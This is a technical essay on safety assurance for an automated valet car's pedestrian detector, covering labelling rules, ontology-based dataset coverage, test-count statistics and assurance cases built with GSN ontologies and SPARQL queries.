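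Engineers can test these requirements automatically without defining what a car is. But the requirements only compare a network's performance on altered images with its performance on clear ones, so a network that recognises half the cars in clear images passes the accuracy requirement if it still recognises half the cars through frost. The requirements also apply to single images, so they do not limit how many times in a row the network can miss an object. Human vision is a poor standard in a dark garage, where the car may need to detect people a driver would not see.

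Many researchers instead accept a partial specification with its assumptions written down, as Salay and Czarnecki have proposed. This is reasonable because a safety requirement concerns only the errors that could lead to harm, so it does not have to settle every use of a word. Salay and colleagues, for example, ignore all misperceptions that play no part in a crash. Emergency braking in the valet car does not depend on whether the figure ahead is an adult, a child in a costume or a dog, so engineers could require the detector to find any solid object above a certain height in the car's path. They would avoid having to define the hardest concept, but the car would sometimes stop needlessly for cardboard boxes.

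The difficulty is what the specification leaves out. Salay and colleagues reserve part of the permitted crash probability for hazards that nobody has described. They suggest estimating this share from a US catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. But the catalogue records crashes with human drivers, and a network may fail in situations where people do not. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also favour partial specification, but they concede that it is hard to define how much is enough and consider monitoring in operation essential.

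Partial specifications can therefore support a safety argument only if someone or something keeps each stated assumption true. The valet requirement above assumes the camera can see at least half of the pedestrian. Wherever a parked van could hide more than half of her, the detector's assumption becomes a safety requirement on the planner, which has to slow the car.

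## Specifying data and measuring test coverage

The example requirement limits how often the valet detector may miss a pedestrian, but testers can check this only for people whom labellers marked as pedestrians in the test images.

Suppose the hazard analysis counts wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles as pedestrians, and a test set contains 1,000 people with these illustrative results:

| Group | People | Missed | Miss rate |
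|---|---|---|---|
| Walking without a bicycle | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| In a wheelchair | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Pushing a bicycle | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

If the labellers put wheelchair users in a separate class and call anyone with a bicycle a cyclist, the miss rate for "pedestrians" is 2%. With a limit of 3%, the same detector outputs pass under the labels but fail under the hazard analysis. If the labellers leave wheelchair users unlabelled, the 48 whom the detector found count as false alarms. Training on images labelled this way teaches the network to ignore people in wheelchairs.

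*Design and Implementation of an Ontology for Semantic Labeling and Testing* (2021) reports that most large open driving datasets define their own terms in incompatible ways, so a team that merges two datasets may combine labels that define "pedestrian" differently. The paper offers a shared vocabulary, the Automotive Global Ontology, for labelling and for scenario-based tests. Westhofen and colleagues point out that its concepts come from existing data formats. This makes datasets easier to combine, but it gives no safety reason for treating two groups of people differently.

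### How the labelling rule changes the miss rate

Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, tested the YOLOv5 detector on wheelchair users under two labelling rules. YOLOv5 is a widely used neural network, and the version tested was trained on the general image collection COCO. Four of the five pedestrian and person datasets they examined contained no wheelchairs.

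Each of 106 test images of wheelchair users has two sets of labels. The merged labels have one box around the person and the chair together, while the split labels have a box for each. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes was at least half of the total area they covered. A network that finds the person but leaves the chair out of the box may therefore fail under the merged labels.

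The team then added 608 images of wheelchair users to the training data and retrained the network.

| Labels | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 87.2% | 94.3% | 15.3% | 76.4% |
| Split | 93.5% | 95.7% | 16.2% | 48.5% |

The split-label figures are based on the assumption that two rows in the paper's results table are swapped. The row printed for the 106 wheelchair images closely matches the results on COCO, while the row printed for a mixture of COCO and wheelchair images does not.

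On this reading, the original network missed 12.8% of wheelchair users under the merged labels and 6.5% under the split labels, so the labelling rule alone nearly doubled the miss rate. Retraining reduced the misses under both rules and improved precision even more. But the added training images came from the same two collections as the test images, so the gain might be smaller in an unfamiliar garage. After retraining with split labels, recall on the ordinary COCO images fell from 74.5% to 73.2%, so developers who add a missing group should retest the groups that were already there.

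Even within the paper, the merged label is called "Person" in one passage and "Person-in-wheelchair" in another. An ontology helps here if labellers record the narrowest class they can and engineers state separately how the classes relate:

- Wheelchair_User ⊑ Pedestrian
- Person_Pushing_Bicycle ⊑ Pedestrian

If the hazard analysis changes, engineers edit an axiom and recalculate the miss rate without relabelling images. Split boxes are similarly more flexible than merged ones because a program can merge two split boxes, provided the labellers recorded who sits in which chair, but it cannot divide a merged box.

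### Collection targets and slices

The concept "half-hidden pedestrian in dim light" also needs a labelling rule. It has to tell labellers how to estimate how much of the body is hidden, and whether to use a light meter or judge the light by eye. A collection target then sets how many separate encounters with such pedestrians the dataset must contain. The slice is the part of the dataset D in which the labels of an image x, together with the ontology O, entail the concept C:

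slice(C) = {x ∈ D : O ∪ labels(x) ⊨ C(x)}

Testers calculate the miss rate on that slice and compare it with the requirement for the same conditions. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes formal links between the two, so that an engineer can look up the images that represent an operating condition or check whether a given image belongs to the ODD.

In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, Herrmann, Witt and colleagues analyse the domain and turn the analysis into an ontology for perception that includes features particularly important to neural networks. They use this method to create a synthetic test dataset for a case resembling the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme.

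The concepts can also come from text. Barzamini and colleagues collected 1,207 words associated with "pedestrian" from books, dictionaries and other sources, and kept the 303 closest in meaning. They then used more than 1.3 million tweets to find relations between these words. The result has 78 entities, including the wheelchair, and 339 relations. The topics found during the process also include "criminal gangs on street" and "collapsing bridge", the latter apparently from news about a footbridge in Florida. Text is useful for finding overlooked groups, but it is a poor source of conditions that cause problems for a camera and that nobody writes about.

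### The emergency-vehicle study

In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gaps that an ontology reveals in a dataset affect the trained detector. They built one ontology of emergency road vehicles, with six categories, and another of image quality, covering blur, contrast, illumination, occlusion and resolution. They converted each image's labels into statements that a program can search, then counted the images for each concept using SPARQL, the standard query language for such data.

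The researchers compiled three training sets of 504 images each. The first covered all the categories and image qualities, the second had no tow trucks, and the third had no haze. The queries detected both gaps. The researchers then trained a YOLOv8 detector on each set and tested it on images of tow trucks and images with haze.

| Test images | Trained on the full set | Trained on the set with the gap |
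|---|---|---|
| Tow trucks | 15 of 16 correct | 0 of 16 correct |
| Hazy images | 10 of 15 correct | 6 of 15 correct |

The score of zero on tow trucks was almost inevitable, because a detector cannot learn to output a label that never appears in its training set. The wheelchair experiment is closer to the valet detector's situation. Before retraining, that network already found about nine in ten wheelchair users, because it could label them "person". When a missing group shares its label with groups that are present, the loss in performance is likely to be smaller and harder to notice.

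The haze result is weak evidence because the difference is only four images. Suppose the first detector succeeded on every hazy image that the second did, plus those four. If the two detectors were equally good, all four would favour the first by chance one time in sixteen. Vonderhaar and colleagues attribute the small difference to the scarcity of haze in the full set, where it appeared in only 20 of 504 images. Overall precision was 0.41 for the detector trained on the full set and 0.74 for the one trained without haze, a difference that the missing haze does not obviously explain. The team recommend repeating the experiment with more images.

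The study also shows how hard it is to meet a collection target. The team wanted 84 images of each vehicle category but ended up with between 84 and 103 of each, because some images showed more than one category. They aimed for equal numbers because the real proportions vary from place to place. Equal numbers in a test set let testers estimate the miss rate for each category with similar precision. However, testers who want the average miss rate on the road must weight the categories by how often the car encounters them.

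A query for an attribute misses images that have no recorded value for it. For the set without tow trucks, the published haze counts add up to 492, but the set has 504 images. Apparently 12 images have no haze label, so a query for hazy images would leave them out even if they showed thick fog. Testers should therefore also count the images that have no value for an attribute.

The limits of each class need the same care. The image-quality ontology divides partial occlusion into bands of 1–40%, 40–60% and 60–80%. The valet requirement applies to pedestrians who are at least half visible, so its boundary falls inside the middle band. A miss rate for that band would mix pedestrians the detector must find with pedestrians for whom the planner must slow the car. Class names can also differ between sources. A garage lit to 120 lux counts as "night" in the image-quality ontology, which applies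 that label to anything under 1,000 lux, but as "sunlight" in the valet parking study's attribute table.

### A checklist of visual hazards

Salay and colleagues suggested CV-HAZOP as a source of conditions that disturb a detector. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, created it by applying the HAZOP method to computer vision in general. They modelled vision as a flow of information from the scene to the algorithm and divided it into seven locations:

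- the light sources
- the medium, such as air
- the individual object
- several objects together
- the camera's optics
- its electronics
- the algorithm

They described these locations with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. The work took a year, and at least three researchers covered each location. They found several dangers for some combinations and none for others, and the final list had 947 entries.

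In one entry, a reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected, and the algorithm mistakes the reflected scene for a real one. The valet parking study left wet floors out of its conditions for detection, and this entry would prompt the engineers to add them.

To test the checklist, six experts applied it to stereo vision, which estimates distance from two camera images. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the existing test data. They then searched three well-known datasets for the relevant hazards.

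| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The newer Middlebury set has fewer image pairs than the older one but contains more kinds of hazard, so size alone is a poor guide to coverage. A hazard counted as found if it appeared in a single image, so these percentages measure only breadth. Testers would need many more examples of each hazard to estimate an error rate.

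Zendel and colleagues also compared the errors of six stereo algorithms in the marked areas with their errors over the whole image. For every algorithm and dataset, the error rate in the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. Boxes of the same size placed at random had roughly the average error, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the result. But the six algorithms follow hand-written rules, and a neural network may make more errors in other places. The KITTI results are also less reliable, because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances often failed on the same reflections and dark surfaces.

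Zendel (2017) followed this with an improved checklist and a survey of 28 stereo datasets from two decades. In the doctoral thesis *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023), the list had grown to more than 1,000 entries, and its uses included planning new datasets as well as finding gaps in old ones.

### Counting combinations and trials

A dataset may contain every condition and still lack dangerous combinations of them, such as dim light with fog. The attribute table of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance has five classes of ambient light, two of vehicle lighting, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed. Together they give

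5 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 combinations.

One trial per combination gives little information about the miss rate. A detector that misses a share p of pedestrians has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n independent trials without a miss. To support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which requires at least 299 trials without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 473 trials. At roughly 300 trials for each of the 1,350 combinations, the total is about 405,000.

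Even then, requiring no misses would reject good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 300 trials, so it would fail in about 350 of the 1,350 combinations by chance. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1% everywhere would pass in about 66 of them, also by chance. Testers who make a separate claim for each combination have to plan for both kinds of error.

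A "trial" here is an encounter with a pedestrian, because successive video frames are not independent. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials n frames are worth, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between them:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 300 frames are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. If the detector misses nobody in those frames, the data support a miss rate below about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent frames would support.

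Testers can save much work by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. The table contains 180 pairs, for example starlight with heavy rain. Covering them all takes at least 25 cases, because the five classes of ambient light and five of fog form 25 pairs, and each case can cover only one of those.

Twenty-five cases are also enough. The set has one case for each pair of an ambient-light class a and a fog class b, both numbered from 0 to 4. The remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5 determine the other four attributes, with the five possible remainders divided among each attribute's two or three classes. Any two of the six values (a, b and the four remainders) take all 25 possible combinations across the cases, so every pair of classes appears.

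Tests that cover only pairs of values may not reveal failures that require three or more conditions at once. A detector that misses people only when it is dark, foggy and raining could pass all 25 cases. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 cases.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) generalises this idea. Testers choose a number k and give each combination of k values a weight, which is the number of data points it must have for coverage to be full. With k = 2 and a weight of 300 throughout, the valet table needs at least 25 × 300 = 7,500 trials. These would support a claim about each pair of conditions, averaged over the other conditions in the test, but not about each of the 1,350 combinations. Cheng and colleagues also allow rules that exclude certain combinations, and express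 the search for the smallest test set as an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. Their prototype generated test cases for an object detector in automated driving.

### Reducing the number of trials

An ontology can help to remove impossible combinations. The valet table defines both fog and snow by visibility. Fog of severity 1 means a visibility of at least 1,610 metres, and heavy snow means less than 500 metres, so the two cannot occur together if both refer to the same measurement. Under that assumption, only 7 of the 15 pairs of fog and snow classes are possible, and 630 combinations remain.

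But under this reading, any dense fog on a summer evening also counts as heavy snow. If the table instead means the visibility that fog alone or snow alone would leave, all 15 pairs are possible. Given an axiom that each scene has one visibility value, a reasoner would correctly remove the 720 combinations. Someone still has to check that the axiom describes the weather and not a flaw in the table.

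The ODD removes more combinations. The valet car's speed limit keeps it in the lowest speed class, which leaves 450 of the original 1,350 combinations. In a closed car park without rain, fog or snow, only the light classes vary, which leaves 10 combinations, or about 3,000 trials. These reductions assume that the speed limiter works and that no fog drifts in through the entrance.

The table also omits occlusion. Adding four occlusion classes raises the number of combinations from 10 to 40 and the number of trials from 3,000 to 12,000. If each combination had to meet the stricter limit of 0.0125%, it would need about 24,000 trials, for a total of about 960,000.

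Engineers can also rank combinations by risk and test the most important ones first. Let wᵢ be the share of encounters that occur in tested combination i, uᵢ the upper bound on the miss rate there, and w₀ the share that occurs in untested combinations. If all the bounds hold, the overall miss rate is at most

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₀

The last term assumes the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in the untested combinations. To keep the overall rate within 0.0125%, those combinations must account for fewer than one encounter in 8,000. Engineers rarely know the frequency of rare conditions that precisely, so the argument depends on good exposure data as well as on the tests. Rare combinations may also affect the same people repeatedly. The overall rate can be low even if a wheelchair user who parks in a dim corner every evening faces a high risk, which is one reason to state specific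 conditions in the requirements.

Simulation reduces the cost of each trial and lets testers create fog or half-hidden pedestrians on demand. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, 2022) describes a master ontology for rare and difficult driving scenarios. A program converts scenarios described with this ontology into a standard format that a simulator can run. Developers can use the results for training as well as testing.

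Testing on simulated images assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes on them as on real ones. Testers can check this for conditions they can also record in a garage, by comparing the miss rates on matching real and simulated slices. For conditions too rare or dangerous to record, they have to assume that the miss rates would still agree. If 300 simulated encounters all use the same three human figures, the encounters are not independent. They may reveal a fault in how the detector handles those figures, but they support only a weak claim about how well it detects people in general.

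None of these methods finds an error caused by something that no attribute describes, such as the pattern on a coat.

### A metric that rewards repetition

The valet parking study measures coverage in a different way. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance call a dataset complete if it includes representative examples of the scenarios that matter to the safety goal. They measure this with

m = n_occurrences / n_total

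where n_occurrences is the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the dataset and n_total is the number of samples. They credit this metric to Cheng and colleagues, but projection coverage is a different criterion, because it requires enough data in each class and not a high share of relevant data overall.

Three imaginary datasets of 10,000 images illustrate why the difference matters. Suppose each of the 1,350 combinations, with a pedestrian present, is a relevant scenario, and all other images are irrelevant.

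| Dataset | m | Combinations covered | Pairs of values covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant scenario, repeated 10,000 times | 1 | 0.07% | 8.3% |
| The 25 pairwise cases once each, 9,975 irrelevant images | 0.0025 | 1.9% | 100% |
| All 1,350 combinations once each, 8,650 irrelevant images | 0.135 | 100% | 100% |

The dataset with the perfect score is the least complete of the three. A developer could also raise the third dataset's score from 0.135 to 1 by deleting its irrelevant images, without adding any new conditions.

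In the valet parking study, the metric is an input to a probabilistic model that estimates how complete the data are and therefore how much confidence to place in the safety argument. Experts set other parts of the model by hand, so they might notice a dataset full of near-identical images and correct for it, but the metric would not reveal the repetition. A better measure is the share of relevant combinations that have at least the required number of independent examples. For the repeated scenario, that share is at most 1 in 1,350, however many copies the dataset contains.

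## Linking claims, requirements and evidence

A test report on the valet detector helps an assurance case only if readers can tell which requirement it supports, which hazard that requirement controls, and which version of the detector the testers used. Engineers usually record these connections in a diagram or a long document, and after retraining the detector they have to read through it to see what the change affects. If they store the case as a graph, a program can follow the connections instead. Castillo Effen (2024), in slides for Lockheed Martin, calls this a digital assurance case and includes links to particular system configurations.

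### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) builds a safety argument from a few kinds of node. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution points to evidence. Other nodes hold the context and the assumptions. A small argument for the valet car might contain these nodes:

| Node | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The moving valet car does not collide with pedestrians |
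| C1 | Context | The ODD: a closed car park, at least 10.8 lux, at most 10 km/h |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about pedestrians the camera can see and pedestrians it cannot |
| G2 | Goal | The detector fails to find a half-visible pedestrian in three frames in at most 0.0125% of encounters |
| G3 | Goal | The planner slows the car wherever a parked vehicle could hide more than half of a pedestrian |
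| A1 | Assumption | The test encounters are independent of one another |
| Sn1 | Solution | Pointer to test report T7 |

Two relations connect the nodes:

- supportedBy(G1, S1), supportedBy(S1, G2), supportedBy(S1, G3), supportedBy(G2, Sn1)
- inContextOf(G1, C1), inContextOf(G2, A1)

Each of these facts consists of two nodes and a relation between them. In the Resource Description Framework (RDF), the standard format for such graphs, this is called a triple. In a tutorial, the Munich research institute fortiss recommends entering each claim and each piece of evidence as an individual with its own identifier, adding its text as a description, and then linking the individuals.

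### The GSN standard as an ontology

In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) translated the binding parts of the GSN standard into OWL, sentence by sentence. They turned its concepts into classes and relations, and its sentences with "must" or "should" into rules. They read the whole document three times and recorded the source text beside each translation, so a reviewer can challenge each one individually. The result has 468 OWL assertions and 58 rules, and also covers the standard's extensions for argument patterns, modules, confidence and objections.

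The rules have an if-then form. One of them, slightly simplified, marks B as not valid if B is in the context of an assumption A and A is not valid. If reviewers discover that the same three actors played the pedestrians in every encounter in T7, they mark A1 as not valid, and the reasoner then marks G2 as not valid. The rules do not mark G2 as valid whenever A1 is valid, because G2 could still be false for other reasons.

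The extension for objections adds the defeater, a goal or solution that challenges another node or a link. It also adds two flags for the challenged part. Engineers should check a part flagged "in doubt" and must revise everything connected to a part flagged "defeated".

OntoGSN also includes a library of SPARQL queries with blanks for the engineer to fill in. One template adds a solution to a goal, and another finds all the evidence beneath a goal. To decide what the queries should cover, the team wrote 15 competency questions, five each for assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors.

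Two of the paper's queries need care as described. The first finds bottom-level goals without a solution by discarding every goal that appears in a "supported by" relation. G3 has no evidence, but it appears in such a relation because it supports S1, so a literal version of the query would miss it. The query should discard only goals that have support of their own. The second finds solutions more than 180 days old by comparing the property "published" with a date, although the paper elsewhere describes "published" as a yes-or-no flag.

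The worked example concerns large language models and their resistance to malicious prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and one question is which goals and strategies the defeater "Jailbreak" affects. Another is how to attach a defeater to the goal "Attack Resistance" as soon as someone stores a new adversarial sample. For the valet car, a similar query could attach a defeater to G2 whenever a tester stores an image of a pedestrian the detector missed. The paper presents the example only through its questions and reports no results from assuring an actual model.

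The team evaluated how well they had built the ontology, but not whether it helps engineers. A scanner for common ontology mistakes found missing declarations and recursive definitions, which the team fixed. It also found untyped classes, which remain because of how their editor handles rules. The reasoner Pellet found no contradictions in a sample case. The team also turned all 15 questions into queries and collected comments from the maintainers of GSN and from other experts. Development has continued, and the latest changes listed in the online documentation, *OntoGSN* by Bueno Momčilović (2025), are from January 2026.

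### Tying hazardous events to goals

OntoGSN covers the argument but has no hazards of its own. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance connect the two for the valet system with a smaller set of axioms. In the notation used so far, the main ones are:

- ⊤ ⊑ ∀relatedTo.Hazardous_Event (anything at the receiving end of "related to" is a hazardous event)
- ∃relatedTo.⊤ ⊑ Top_Level_Goal (anything related to something is a top-level goal)
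- ⊤ ⊑ ∀supportedBy.(Goal ⊔ Strategy ⊔ Solution) (whatever supports something is a goal, a strategy or a solution)
- ⊤ ⊑ ∀hasEvidence.Evidence (anything at the receiving end of "has evidence" is evidence)
- hasEvidence ⊑ supportedBy (a goal's evidence also supports it)
- Support_Goal ≡ Goal ⊓ ∃supports.⊤ (a support goal is exactly a goal that supports something)
- Top_Level_Goal ≡ Goal ⊓ ¬Support_Goal (a top-level goal is exactly a goal that supports nothing)

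If H1 is the hazard that the moving car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path, an engineer can enter relatedTo(G1, H1) and hasEvidence(G2, T7). A program can then follow the links from H1 through G1, S1 and G2 to the test report T7.

The first two axioms are range and domain axioms. A reasoner uses them to infer types, not to check the data as a programmer used to databases would probably expect. If an engineer enters relatedTo(T7, H1) by mistake, the reasoner infers that the test report T7 is a top-level goal. It reports an error only if another axiom rules this out, for example by declaring that nothing is both evidence and a goal.

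Even that extra axiom needs care, because the study treats evidence as a kind of support. From hasEvidence(G2, T7), the reasoner infers that T7 supports G2, and therefore that T7 is a goal, a strategy or a solution. If engineers declared evidence disjoint from all three, every link to evidence would cause a contradiction. OntoGSN avoids this problem by separating the solution, which is part of the argument, from the document it points to. The valet ontology could do the same by linking G2 to Sn1 and Sn1 to T7, and dropping the axiom that makes evidence a kind of support.

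Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner cannot class G1 as a top-level goal just because the graph contains no node that G1 supports, since such a node might exist unrecorded. Once an engineer links G1 to a hazard by entering relatedTo(G1, H1), the domain axiom makes G1 a top-level goal. In practice, a goal therefore counts as top-level because somebody linked it to a hazard, regardless of its position in the argument.

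An engineer may reasonably want to link the detector goal G2 directly to H1, since missed pedestrians cause that hazard. But the reasoner then infers that G2 is top-level and supports nothing, which contradicts the recorded fact that G2 supports S1. A weaker axiom, ∃relatedTo.⊤ ⊑ Goal, would allow the link.

Some of the printed definitions are also malformed. One of them reads:

- Hazardous_Event ≡ Event ⊓ ¬dependsOnConsequence

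The right-hand side combines a class, which is a set of things, with a relation, which is a set of pairs, and the two cannot be combined. The intended class is presumably ¬∃dependsOnConsequence.⊤, the things that depend on no consequence event. An OWL editor would not accept the printed form as a class, so the file Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built in the editor Protégé probably differs from the paper.

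Correcting the notation reveals a fault in the content. The study sorts events into occurrence events, which lead up to a hazard, hazardous events, and consequence events, which follow from it. The corrected definitions would be:

- Occurrence_Event ≡ Event ⊓ (¬∃dependsOnHazardous.⊤ ⊔ ¬∃dependsOnConsequence.⊤)
- Hazardous_Event ≡ Event ⊓ ¬∃dependsOnConsequence.⊤
- Consequence_Event ≡ Event ⊓ ¬∃dependsOnOccurrence.⊤

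Every hazardous event now also counts as an occurrence event, because it satisfies the second condition in the "or". An event that depends on nothing, such as the first cause in a chain, belongs to all three classes. Engineers already know each event's type from the hazard analysis, so it is simpler to enter the types directly and declare the three classes disjoint.

Two smaller errors are easy to correct. One axiom, supportedBy ⊑ supportedBy, adds nothing because it is true of any relation. It may be a misprint for the rule that support is transitive, under which Sn1 would also support G1. Another axiom restricts confidence values to things that are both a goal and a solution, where "or" would make sense. The implementation is a proof of concept, but reusing the axioms as printed would reproduce both errors.

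### Finding what is missing

To find gaps, engineers need a closed-world check, which treats an unrecorded link as absent, at least while the check runs. SPARQL provides one with the condition "not exists", which holds if a pattern has no match in the data. A query for goals that support no node returns only G1.

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, serves the same purpose for rules that must always hold. Gallina (2025), in *Ontology-based representation for assurance and compliance*, describes it as a standard language for validating RDF graphs against constraints. A constraint, or "shape", could require that every hazardous event be linked to at least one goal, and that this relation link hazardous events only to goals. If the engineer links T7 to H1 by mistake, validation reports a violation. Engineers who follow AMLAS could also write a shape for each document the method requires.

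The order of reasoning and checking affects the result. If the reasoner runs first, it infers that the misplaced T7 is a goal, and the shape that requires a goal reports no error. Engineers should therefore check types on the data as entered, and check for missing links after the reasoning. If the data contain only "supported by" links and a query searches for "supports" links, every goal seems to be top-level until the reasoner has added the inverse links.

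Three queries find the gaps that matter most for a learned component:

1. Find every hazard for which no component requirement exists among the goals that support its top-level goal.
2. Find every component requirement for which no solution exists that points to a test report.
3. Find every requirement on the detector whose test report does not come from a run with the current model version.

The first query needs a class for component requirements, which the valet study's printed axioms lack. The third needs a record of how each report came about. *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, uses general relations for this, including "was generated by", "used" and "was derived from". With them, the third query looks like this in SPARQL:

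```
SELECT ?goal ?report
WHERE {
  ?goal gsn:supportedBy ?solution .
  ?solution a gsn:Solution ;
            avp:refersTo ?report .
  ?report avp:about avp:detector .
  avp:detector avp:currentVersion ?current .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?report avp:wasGeneratedBy ?run .
    ?run avp:used ?current .
  }
}
```

Words with a question mark are blanks for the program to fill. The prefix "gsn" marks OntoGSN's terms, and "avp" marks terms that the valet project would define. The lines that declare the prefixes come before the query. The first five lines inside the outer braces find each detector report that supports a goal, along with the detector's current version. The filter keeps a report only if no run with that version produced it, so the query also returns reports with no recorded version.

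Suppose T7 comes from version 1.3 of the detector, but the current version is 1.4. Suppose also that nobody has tested the planner, and that the graph contains a second hazard, H2, in which the valet car brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there.

| Query | Result | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards without a component requirement | H2 | Limit the detector's false alarms |
| Requirements without test evidence | G3 | Test the planner near parked vehicles |
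| Evidence from another model version | G2, with report T7 | Repeat the tests with version 1.4, or justify keeping the old result |

The query can return an empty result even when there are gaps. If nobody has entered the detector's current version, the fifth line finds no match and the query returns nothing. A shape that requires exactly one current version for every component would expose this. The record can also be wrong. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications rely on language models that outside suppliers may update without notice. If a supplier replaced the detector's weights without notice, the graph would still show version 1.4.

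### Metadata for models and datasets

The version query depends on good records of models and data. Companies in the car industry pass trained models along the supply chain, often with little structured information about them. Novacek, Ahari and colleagues built a platform for exchanging such models and an ontology of 47 classes to describe them (*Ontology-supported AI Model and Dataset Management*, 2026). Users can search for a model by its metadata, try it online, and download it with a small OWL file that describes it.

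The example is a classifier that predicts whether a program's next instruction will be in the processor's fast memory. Its entry lists the version (1.0), the software framework, the task, the dataset and an average precision of 0.9794. The middle column below would be a good start for a safety argument, but engineers would also need the right-hand column.

| Item | In the published concepts and example | To add for the valet detector |
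|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, author, framework, task, inputs, outputs, parameters | Checksum of the weights file; parent version |
| Dataset | Name, author, location, size, split into training and test data | Version; checksum; labelling rules |
| Score | Metric, value, unit | Test set; slice; number of independent encounters; confidence bound |

The most serious omission is that the example links the score to the model but not to particular test data. A miss rate that is not tied to a slice of the test data cannot support G2, which concerns half-visible pedestrians. The dataset's location is a file path, and the file's contents can change without the path changing.

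Some choices in the example would also cause problems in queries. The relation "has score" holds both the model's precision and the memory size of 2048 bytes, so a search for high scores would have to exclude parameters like memory size. The precision is also stored as text. In SPARQL, comparing text with a number fails and removes the row, so a query for models scoring above 0.9 would omit this one unless it first converted the text.

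### The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit

GE Aerospace and Galois developed a much larger system, the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK), for a US defence research programme on certifying software. According to Vanderbilt ISIS's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, RACK collects data from requirements tools, code repositories, modelling platforms and build systems in a single knowledge graph. Users can query the data, check it against the ontology and use it to build assurance arguments.

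RACK enforces many of its ontology's axioms as closed-world checks. While loading data, it checks that both ends of every link have the types required by the domain and range axioms, instead of inferring those types. It checks limits on numbers, such as at least one description per requirement, only after loading all the data, because the counts are incomplete until then. RACK turns each of these limits into a query that lists the violations. Its ready-made queries include ones that find requirements with no tests, with failed tests and with no passed tests.

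In a graph of this size, the same item often appears under two names. If one tool writes a requirement's identifier with a hyphen and another writes it with a dash, the graph contains two entries for the same requirement, and a test linked to one makes the other appear untested. RACK has a tool that suggests likely duplicates, and a person decides whether to merge them. The valet project would have the same problem if its testers wrote "v1.4" and its developers wrote "1.4.0" for the same version.

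*DesCert* loads evidence from its own tools into RACK. *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* combines RACK with the Evidential Tool Bus and demonstrates the combination on an industrial aviation workflow. Sorokin and colleagues also used the Evidential Tool Bus for the valet system's assurance case. RACK's users have mostly worked on conventional software. To use it for a detector, engineers would have to add slices, labelling rules and model versions to its ontology.

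### Complete graphs with weak arguments

Engineers can fill every gap the queries find and still have a poor argument. Suppose they add a false-alarm limit for H2, test the planner, and replace T7 with a report on version 1.4 that covers 300 independent encounters without a failure. All three queries now return nothing. But 300 encounters support only a failure rate below about 1%, which is 80 times the limit in G2. The link shows only that a test report exists, so the reader still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

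Engineers can put part of that judgement into the graph. If they store the limit of 0.0125% with G2 and the upper bound of 1% with the report, a fourth query can list every requirement whose evidence is too weak. The query would catch this case, but it would not reveal that the testers had used only three actors or had left wheelchair users out of the definition of "pedestrian".

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) present argument templates for autonomous systems that require a "side claim" to justify each step from evidence to claim. For the new report, the side claim would have to be that 300 encounters are enough to establish a rate of 0.0125%, and a reviewer would probably notice the mistake once somebody wrote it down. They also distinguish defeaters that give reasons to think a claim is false from those that only weaken its support. A second test with five failures in 300 encounters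 would be of the first kind, and the discovery about the three actors would be of the second. A query can list all the open defeaters that somebody has thought of and entered, but no others.

The tools' developers mostly accept this limit. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues state that OntoGSN does not check whether the text in a node is valid. Diller (2026) says that RISKMAN, an ontology with SHACL shapes for the risk files of medical devices, cannot determine whether a safety measure is technically adequate because it was not designed to. One of OntoGSN's auditor questions is riskier because it concerns how to mark every element connected to a valid benchmark dataset as valid too, a step that the ontology's own rules omit. A valid dataset does not make the claims above it true, so an auditor should not run such a query without reviewing each element.

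Strong evidence for every lower goal may not be enough to support the top goal. MISRA warns of this for its own claim structures, because new behaviour can emerge when the parts work together, or one party may rely on a false assumption about another's work. In the valet argument, the detector team may assume that the planner slows the car near every parked van, while the planner team assumes this only for vans on its map. The car could then hit someone who steps out from behind an unmapped van, even if G2 and G3 each have good evidence. An engineer can enter both assumptions in the graph and link them to the goals so that a reviewer can compare them.

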